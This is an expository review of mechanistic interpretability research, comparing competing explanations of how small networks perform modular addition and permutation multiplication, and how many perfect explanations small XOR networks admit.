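Language models make each of these choices harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different texts on different runs, so there may be no single output number to explain. The natural unit could be a word fragment, a word, a passage or a whole document. Occlusion could also give a word very different scores depending on how the word is removed. Deleting "Canada" from "The city of Chicago is in Canada" leaves a broken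 sentence, while replacing it with "Illinois" makes the sentence true.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a 2026 study of classifiers trained on dictionary features from GPT-2 Small, avoids most of these difficulties because each output is a single classification and the features are entries in a fixed dictionary. However, the scores explain a classifier applied to GPT-2's activations and do not show how GPT-2 itself produces text.

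Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier position, so they once seemed to provide a ready-made attribution for text. Critics found that quite different attention patterns can lead to nearly identical predictions, which means the weights do not uniquely explain a prediction.

A more promising way to settle disputes about text is to create a case where the answer is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for finding faults in text classifiers. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check which attribution methods rank it near the top. The evidence that the model relies on the word does not come from any of the competing methods, but a method that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler dependence that nobody planted.

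## Two algorithms proposed for networks that do modular addition

Attribution methods score a network's inputs but don't describe the steps between input and output. Researchers have tried to describe those steps completely for small networks trained on arithmetic. They have mostly studied modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number n. Clock hours work this way with n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023, two papers described different algorithms for this task, but a later study of the same trained networks concluded that there was only one.

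### Numbers as angles

The network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number. After training, the embeddings often lie on circles, with the number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n.

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle in order, and with n = 59 and k = 17 each number sits 17 places on from the previous one. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and because a full turn returns to the start, no separate step is needed to take the remainder.

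If the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), the right answer gets the highest score, 1. But with n = 59 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers get 0.994. A circle with a different frequency puts different numbers next to the right answer, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained with n = 113. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. They concluded that the network adds angles using two standard identities:

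cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Researchers now call this procedure the Clock. It requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the procedure to other groups, such as permutations.

The evidence came mainly from the outputs and the MLP neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs (its preactivation) and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Nanda and colleagues found that the network computed its logits from ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each of five frequencies. A multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained over 90% of the variance along each direction, and terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablating any one of the five frequencies clearly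 increased the network's error, while ablating everything except these five reduced it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two similar networks trained with n = 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant attention, which adds the information from the two positions with fixed weights and so cannot multiply one by the other. They proposed that Model A adds the two points as vectors:

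(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The result lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. The neurons then double the angle by means of the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values, and ReLU neurons compute those easily. The score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. Their average is a vector of length 0.26 at 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The average of 6 and 7 lies on the same line on the other side of the centre, with length 0.97, and also gives 1. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. The algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average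 to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Two measures were meant to tell the algorithms apart automatically. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, whose logits depend on a − b, and it was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. These gradients should be symmetric for the Pizza but generally not for the Clock, and the measure was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

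Zhong and colleagues also reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the model's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

They next trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention were mostly Pizzas and those with a lot were mostly Clocks, though some appeared to be hybrids. Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. After several tries, they obtained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that both measures classed as a Pizza.

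### All the neurons of one frequency

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded Models A and B and examined them differently. They tabulated each neuron's preactivation on all 3,481 input pairs and found the neuron's dominant frequency. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and computed the principal components of each group, the directions in which its preactivations vary most.

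Their analysis assumes "simple neurons", with preactivation

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If each neuron has equal phases, this expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

Every neuron in the group then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum. Over all input pairs, these coordinates fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons mix the four quantities cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another, and all such pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b projects the torus onto the disc.

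For the frequency that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted, two components explained over 99% of the variance in Model A, Model B and MLP-Add, a network without attention that adds the two embeddings. In MLP-Concat, which also lacks attention but places the embeddings side by side, four components explained about 25% each, as they would for a torus.

| | Model A ("Pizza") | Model B ("Clock") |
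|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Variance in two components, one frequency | over 99% | over 99% |

The last row alone does not rule out the Clock, because cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) are also only two quantities. The shape of the plot is better evidence, because a Clock would put all 3,481 pairs on 59 points around a circle, whereas Model B's pairs filled a disc almost identical to Model A's. Model B, the standard example of a Clock, therefore represented its inputs the way the Pizza does at the point where the MLP receives them.

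The pattern held in 703 new networks of each architecture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With both kinds of attention, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were 0.03 apart on a standard distance measure, while the distribution for MLP-Concat was 0.17 to 0.20 from either. In networks with up to three layers, they also used software that counts the holes in a shape. It mostly found discs in the first layer for both kinds of attention. It sometimes reported a disc at the output too, but in every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

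These results are compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured in their network, because they looked at neurons after ReLU. A nonlinear operation can create products from a sum. For example, squaring cos wa + cos wb produces the term 2 cos wa · cos wb, which equals cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b)). The bend in ReLU has a similar effect. Finding cos(w(a+b)) after ReLU therefore doesn't show that attention had already multiplied the inputs.

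### What the theorem's assumptions leave open

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a group of simple neurons has either the two-dimensional or the four-dimensional structure if the phases for the two inputs have the same distribution. They add that the Clock cannot occur under these conditions and "does not occur naturally in practice." The claim that it cannot occur is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a simple neuron, which includes no product of a term in a and a term in b. The claim about practice depends on how well the formula fits real neurons.

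In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) fitted waves to first-layer neurons in MLPs and in transformers with both kinds of attention, over many learning rates and random seeds. In most settings they could replace the neurons with the fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary attention some first-layer neurons also carry a term that depends on the sum a + b, as in the Clock. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, so it would be fairer to call the Clock "rare and partial" than "absent".

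The disc and the torus are also the ends of a continuous range. If a neuron's two phases differ by δ, a fraction sin²(δ/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. If the phases are independent, half the variance lies there on average, which gives four equal components, as in MLP-Concat. In Model B the fraction is under 1%, so the two phases typically agree to within about 11 degrees. A network with a typical difference of 60 degrees would have a quarter of its variance outside the disc, and calling it a disc or a torus would be arbitrary.

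The theorem also covers only the preactivations of the first layer. It does not describe how the network computes its logits from them, the step where Zhong and colleagues found the clearest differences.

### What the original measures still detect

The discs do not invalidate the measures in the table, because both come from the same two networks. The networks do differ in what they compute. A distance irrelevance of 0.85 means that the difference a − b explains at most 28% of the variance in Model B's correct logits (1 − 0.85²), while the limit for Model A is 97%. Model B also stayed perfectly accurate with three circles, unlike Model A.

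The outputs of Nanda and colleagues' network do not look like those of a pure Pizza either. In a pure Pizza's logits, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) can explain at most (2/π)² / ½ = 81% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues measured 95% in their network.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues retested both measures on their new networks and called the distance between the two kinds of attention small. They reported a distance of 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which is too large to call small. They are right that the ranges overlap, so neither measure can always identify a single network's architecture.

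They suggest that the measures detect only how closely the phases align, since MLP-Add and MLP-Concat fall at opposite extremes. That may explain much of the variation, but it does not explain Model B, whose gradients are far from symmetric even though its phases nearly align in the plotted group. This may be because gradients describe small changes to the embeddings that no actual number produces. A network could treat a and b symmetrically on all 3,481 real pairs but asymmetrically on embeddings between them. The other frequencies in Model B might also look less like discs.

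### "The same algorithm" at different levels

McCracken and colleagues describe a common algorithm at a higher level and call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With n = 59 and frequency 15, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Adding up the contributions from all the frequencies picks out the number that belongs to every set.

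This description predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for n up to several thousand. The prediction does not hold for every network that can do modular addition, since one-layer networks without learned embeddings use about n/2 frequencies.

However, the description allows the lower-level details to differ. McCracken and colleagues wrote that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. By "algorithm" they mean the strategy of the whole network, whereas Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues meant what the network does with a single frequency. Two networks can therefore share an overall strategy but process individual frequencies differently. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish algorithms in yet another way. They say that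 all their successful networks learned one algorithm, although the effective number of neurons carrying it out ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

At the most general level, the claim of a shared algorithm is almost uninformative. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that all four architectures approximate one map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers, but any network that adds correctly and stores numbers as angles must do that. Their formula for the map is the pair of identities that define the Clock, so this level of description doesn't distinguish a Pizza from a Clock.

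The unit of analysis therefore explains much, but not all, of the original conflict. Zhong and colleagues compared the outputs and gradients of whole networks, and explicitly defined the Pizza by its output pattern, not its circuit. Grouping neurons by frequency showed that networks with different output patterns can have the same first-layer representation. It is still unclear how Model B gets from a disc to logits that depend so little on a − b. The neurons that carry a Clock-like term are an obvious candidate, which an intervention could test. If removing that term lowered Model B's distance irrelevance towards 0.17, a small amount of Clock would be responsible for the difference.

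## Two algorithms proposed for networks that multiply permutations

Addition modulo n is a group operation, a rule for combining the elements of a set in which any step can be undone. Permutations, the ways of rearranging a fixed number of items, also form a group, but the result of multiplying them depends on their order. In 2023 and 2024 two teams trained the same kind of small network to multiply permutations and reached incompatible conclusions about how it did so. A third team then worked out how the two teams' observations fit together.

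### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges five items in places 1 to 5, and the 120 possible permutations form the group S5. The product xy means "apply y, then x". For example, if y swaps the items at places 3 and 5, and x swaps those at places 1 and 3, then xy moves the item at place 5 to place 3 and then to place 1. The network receives x and y and has to choose xy from the 120 permutations.

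A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products and inverses stay in the set. The 24 permutations that leave the item at place 5 in place are a subgroup, because performing two of them in a row also leaves it there. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, if we multiply these 24 on the left by the swap of 3 and 5, we get the 24 permutations that move the item at place 5 to place 3. The subgroup has five left cosets, one for each place where the item can end up. Multiplying on the right groups the permutations by which item ends up at place 5.

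A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). With three items, the matrix with rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1) can represent the swap of places 1 and 2, since it turns the vector (p, q, r) into (q, p, r). The corresponding 5 × 5 matrices for S5 all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Splitting off that direction leaves the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

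The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split any further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation gives the other four-dimensional representation, sign-standard.

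### An account based on multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. The input weights convert x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(xy).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer z the score tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z.

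The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the standard representation, it equals the number of items that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1, so it is 4 for the permutation that does nothing and at most 2 for any other. Applying xy and then undoing z does nothing only if z = xy, so the right answer gets the highest score. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

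Most of the evidence came from one S5 network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Its input weights occupied only 17 of 120 dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of a standard matrix plus one sign. The neurons also divided cleanly, with 119 using the standard representation, 7 using the sign and 2 never active. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices ρ(xy) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. Ablating the standard part of ρ(xy) raised the loss, the network's average error, from 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing.

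The second step was the least well explained. ρ(xy) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, while ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately accounted for 77%. A neuron adds its two inputs and applies ReLU, which is not an obvious way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices. The paper shows the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign.

### An account based on detecting cosets

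Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for S5 and S6, the permutations of six items. They noticed that a neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and these numbers were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

Their worked example is a neuron that tests whether xy moves the item at place 5 to place 1. The left number depends on which item x moves to place 1, and the right number on where y moves the item at place 5:

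| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left number, if x moves the item at k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right number, if y moves the item at place 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If y moves the item at place 5 to place 3, and x then moves the item at place 3 to place 1, the numbers are 0 and 0. In general, if y moves the item at place 5 to place j, and x moves the item at place i to place 1, the sum is 2(j − i). It is zero exactly when i = j, which is when xy moves the item at place 5 to place 1.

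There are 25 combinations of i and j. The sum is zero in 5 of them, positive in 10 and negative in 10, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. A positive output means that xy does not move the item from 5 to 1, but an output of zero is ambiguous. A neuron with the opposite signs covers the other 10 cases, so both neurons output zero only for a match. With this test for every combination of starting place and final place, the network can identify the product by elimination.

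To check how common such neurons were, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For every neuron they searched all the subgroups for the one that minimised

C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance).

C was below 1 for over 99.2% of the neurons, and below 0.000001 for the vast majority. Even the threshold of 1 is fairly strict, because C adds up the variances within cosets instead of averaging them. With five cosets, C < 1 means the average variance within a coset is less than a fifth of the total variance. Removing every neuron that missed the threshold left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

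Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks to test particular properties of the circuit. If a neuron works by cancellation, flipping the sign of both numbers should do no harm, while flipping only one should be disastrous. Adding positive noise should do more damage than adding negative noise, because it pushes sums of zero above the ReLU threshold. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron would then be zero only for a match. All of these predictions came true. The absolute value reduced the average loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, which they considered very strange if the matrix account were right.

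They had other reasons to reject that account. Apart from the sign representation, they found no representation matrices in the weights, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the neurons. The output weights of neurons tuned to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only the type of subgroup, such as "leaves item 1 alone" and "leaves item 2 alone", the correlation was −0.2%, although these neurons often use the same representation. This suggests that cosets describe the output weights more naturally than representations do.

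### Evidence that fitted both accounts

The logits could not show which algorithm a network used. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is the number of items that xy and z move to the same place, minus 1. Each such item corresponds to one coset that contains both xy and z. Counting shared cosets therefore gives the same scores, up to a constant, as multiplying the matrices and taking the trace. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and used it to argue that most of the earlier evidence supported their account equally well.

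The interventions were less decisive than they looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the single element 0, so a network has no useful cosets to detect. The interventions nevertheless changed the loss in much the same way:

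| Intervention | Mean loss, S5 | Mean loss, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Flip both signs | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Flip the left sign only | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 0.0021 | 0.78 |

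Wu and colleagues also explain why the absolute value helps. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and when the network adds up its neurons' contributions, the t/2 parts cancel, leaving only the |t|/2 parts. Replacing ReLU with |t| therefore roughly doubles the logits. This makes the network's predictions more confident, which lowers the loss if they are already right.

The size of the effect supports this. When a network is nearly always right, its loss on an input is roughly e^(−m), where m is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the next highest logit, so doubling the logits should roughly square the loss. Squaring 0.071 gives 0.005, close to the measured 0.0045. For S5 the same calculation gives 4 × 10⁻¹², which is about ten times too high but still a reasonable estimate, given that the loss fell by a factor of five million.

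A looser version of the coset account might still cover addition modulo 53. McCracken and colleagues describe neurons in modular addition networks as learning "approximate cosets", the sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers from the previous section. But if the looser account does cover this case, the interventions support a broad family of circuits that work by cancellation, not the specific circuit Stander and colleagues proposed for S5.

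### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu and colleagues trained their own S5 networks and found that in every one, each neuron's weights used a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. The two earlier teams therefore disagreed only in what they had inferred from their measurements.

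The link between the two properties is geometric. The standard representation of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, and each of its matrices permutes these vectors. For S4, the space has three dimensions and the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues recovered directly from the weights of networks trained on S4. They use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that ρ permutes.

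Let b be one of these vectors and a any fixed direction, and consider the function

f(x) = aᵀρ(x)b.

The matrix ρ(x) moves b to one of the five vectors, and f(x) is the coordinate of that vector along a. The function uses only the entries of ρ(x), so it has the first property. Its value depends only on where b ends up, so it is constant on cosets and takes at most five values. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example neuron are the coordinates of five such vectors.

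Neither property alone is enough to give this form. If we add 1 to each of those five numbers, the function is still constant on the same cosets, but it gains a constant part that belongs to the trivial representation. The coset account therefore does not explain why the five numbers add up to zero. The trace of ρ(x) uses only one representation, but it reaches its maximum at a single permutation, so it can't be constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have the form aᵀρ(x)b, with b in a ρ-set. For a single set of weights, their description is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations combined.

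They add an explanation of how the neurons work together. A complete circuit for the standard representation has 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors or, equivalently, each combination of a starting place s and a final place t. All 25 use the same direction a, and so the same five coordinates c₁, …, c₅. If x moves the item at place i to t, and y moves the item at s to place j, the neuron for s and t outputs ReLU(cᵢ − cⱼ). A positive output lowers the scores of all answers that move the item at s to t, relative to the other answers.

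Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest score. In terms of places, any candidate answer moves five items, so only the five neurons that match its moves can lower its relative score. For the right answer, i equals j in all five, so none of them is active. For a wrong answer, at least one of the five differences cᵢ − cⱼ is not zero, provided the coordinates are all different. The differences add up to zero, because each coordinate is added once and subtracted once, so at least one difference is positive and the wrong answer loses points. The circuit does not need extra neurons with opposite signs to resolve the ambiguity of a single neuron, and it never multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

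### Why networks prefer one representation

The new account also explains a puzzle in the earlier results. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, and the networks learned the standard representation much more often than sign-standard, although both have four dimensions. The researchers had expected the choice between the two to be arbitrary. Sign-standard even performs better for a given total size of the weights.

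The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors. In sign-standard, an odd permutation also reverses a vector's direction, so the smallest ρ-set contains those five vectors and their opposites. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons and sign-standard needs 10² = 100. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches how often networks learn them, while ranking them by dimension does not. The six-dimensional representation has a smallest ρ-set of 20 vectors and would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

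This explains the general pattern well, but networks can't strictly need a complete circuit. One of the five-dimensional representations would need 12² = 144 neurons for a complete circuit, and some networks learned it with only 128. They presumably used an incomplete set of pairs.

The preference may also depend on the kind of network. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. When they trained very wide networks like this on S4, the networks learned larger representations more often, not less. They attribute this to the random initial weights, in which a larger representation starts with a larger share. A shortage of neurons probably matters most in narrow networks, such as those with 128 neurons.

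He and colleagues also prove part of Wu's description for any finite group. Using an approximation to the loss that holds while the logits are small, they show that each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. Within it, the weights take the form aᵀρ(x)b. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. These results further support the idea that representations are the units of learning. But the theorem of He and colleagues doesn't require b to belong to a ρ-set, so it doesn't explain why the S5 networks' weights are constant on cosets.

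### Explanations as guarantees of accuracy

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions, so they used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had introduced on networks that find the largest of several numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Researchers turn their explanation of the network into a program, called the verifier, which takes the network's weights and returns a percentage. The true accuracy must never be lower than that percentage, even if the explanation is wrong.

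The verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those pairs the real network must also be right.

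An incorrect explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the limit in step 3 is large and the guarantee is weak. A good explanation also makes verification faster. In the circuit of Wu and colleagues, changing x and y only rearranges the scores among the candidate answers, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs and one run of the idealised network finds it. For a group with |G| elements, trying every input takes time proportional to |G|³, whereas their verifier takes time proportional to |G|².

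They applied three verifiers to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average was 50.4% because the ρ-set verifier guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them did not fit the account. In some, the direction a varied across neurons, and in others some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. The mean guarantee for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, those 45 networks contributed practically nothing to the average.

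For the networks that fit, this is strong evidence, because a guarantee of nearly 100% cannot come from a misleading choice of inputs or a lucky intervention. The time saved is smaller than the 0.75 seconds suggests, because that figure excludes the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated the search, ran it several times for each network, and kept the version with the best guarantee. Choosing the best version does not undermine the guarantee, because the verifier does not assume the explanation is correct. The guarantee covers only accuracy, and attempts to obtain a meaningful limit on the loss failed.

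The 0% is much weaker evidence against the coset account. Verifying an explanation requires translating it from words into a program, and there is no formal rule for doing this. Stander and colleagues did not specify the exact output weights, or which values a neuron should take on each coset beyond requiring that they cancel in the right cases. Wu and colleagues, who wrote both verifiers, had to assume the worst case for everything left unspecified. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary and that the coset account is still partly right. They see the two kinds of test as complementary, because a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation and a tight guarantee is strong evidence for one.

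All 100 S5 networks had both properties the earlier teams observed, but only 55 combined their neurons as the new account describes. A larger share of networks departed from the account on other groups, with 48% on S4 and 78% on A5, the group of even permutations of five items. The networks with an inconsistent direction a had higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suggest that training had stopped at a poor solution. For the networks with missing pairs, they speculate that the neurons present approximate the full sum. The two earlier accounts are therefore compatible as descriptions of individual neurons, but nobody has yet explained how nearly half of the S5 networks get their answers.

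Researchers could in principle use compact proofs to choose between explanations of other networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, since a simpler explanation should allow a faster verifier. So far researchers have applied them only to small networks that perform tasks such as modular addition, because they had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models, and proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can learn one dictionary for several layers.

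## Small logic networks with many perfect explanations

Compact proofs can only compare explanations that somebody has already proposed, and researchers happened to propose two for the permutation networks. In a small enough network, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logic functions. A typical network had dozens of explanations with perfect scores, and many had thousands.

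### Two search strategies

The main example is XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A full explanation must include the logical steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out. Researchers can look for either the steps or the neurons first.

Some start with a circuit. They look for a subset of the network that does the task by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes. The score for the first step is

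circuit error = share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs.

Others start with an algorithm, such as the formula ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B), where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". They then search for neurons that hold its intermediate values, ¬(A ∧ B) and A ∨ B. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. For A ∨ B, the test works as follows:

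1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, say (0, 0) and (1, 0).
2. Run the formula on the base, but give A ∨ B the value it has on the source. Here A ∨ B becomes 1, ¬(A ∧ B) stays at 1, and the output changes from 0 to 1.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the neuron that supposedly holds A ∨ B the activation it has on the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all base and source pairs for which the network and the formula give the same output after corresponding interventions. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. An alignment between a formula and a network is perfect if every intermediate value has an IIA of 1.

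### The XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its circuits and found 85 with zero error. They interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also tried starting from algorithms. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect alignments with the network, including some for each formula.

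They give a fuller list for another network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four aligned with this network, in 12 ways altogether. The two shortest formulas each fitted in two places in the first hidden layer:

| Formula | Intermediate value | First alignment | Second alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) | ¬(A ∧ B) | neuron 2 | neuron 2 |
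| | A ∨ B | neuron 3 | neuron 1 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | A ∧ B | neuron 2 | neuron 2 |
| | ¬(A ∨ B) | neuron 3 | neuron 1 |

These two formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and neuron 2 carries the same information whether we read it as A ∧ B or as its negation. The disagreement about location is more substantial, because neurons 1 and 3 are different parts of the network.

The other two formulas add a redundant step. One of them, ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∧ (A ∨ B), computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is on. In one of its alignments, neuron 1 holds ¬(A ∨ B) and neuron 3 holds A ∨ B. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give neuron 1 its activation from (1, 0), the first formula in the table, with A ∨ B at neuron 1, predicts an output of 1. The longer formula predicts 0, because neuron 3 keeps its value from (0, 0), where A ∨ B is false. The network can produce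 only one of these outputs, so by the definition above at least one of the alignments should score less than 1. Méloux and colleagues list both as valid. Their search presumably used a looser check, in which case four formulas is an overcount. The counts of perfect circuits do not depend on this check.

The network has only four distinct inputs, and the search covered every circuit. All 59 circuits reproduce the network's output exactly, so more sampling would not rank one above another. Their disagreement therefore can't come from estimation error, the only one of the four sources described earlier that shrinks with more data.

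### Network size, tasks and training

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The larger counts are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

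The number of perfect explanations fell as a single network had to compute more logic functions at once, then levelled off after about four functions. This suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the alternatives.

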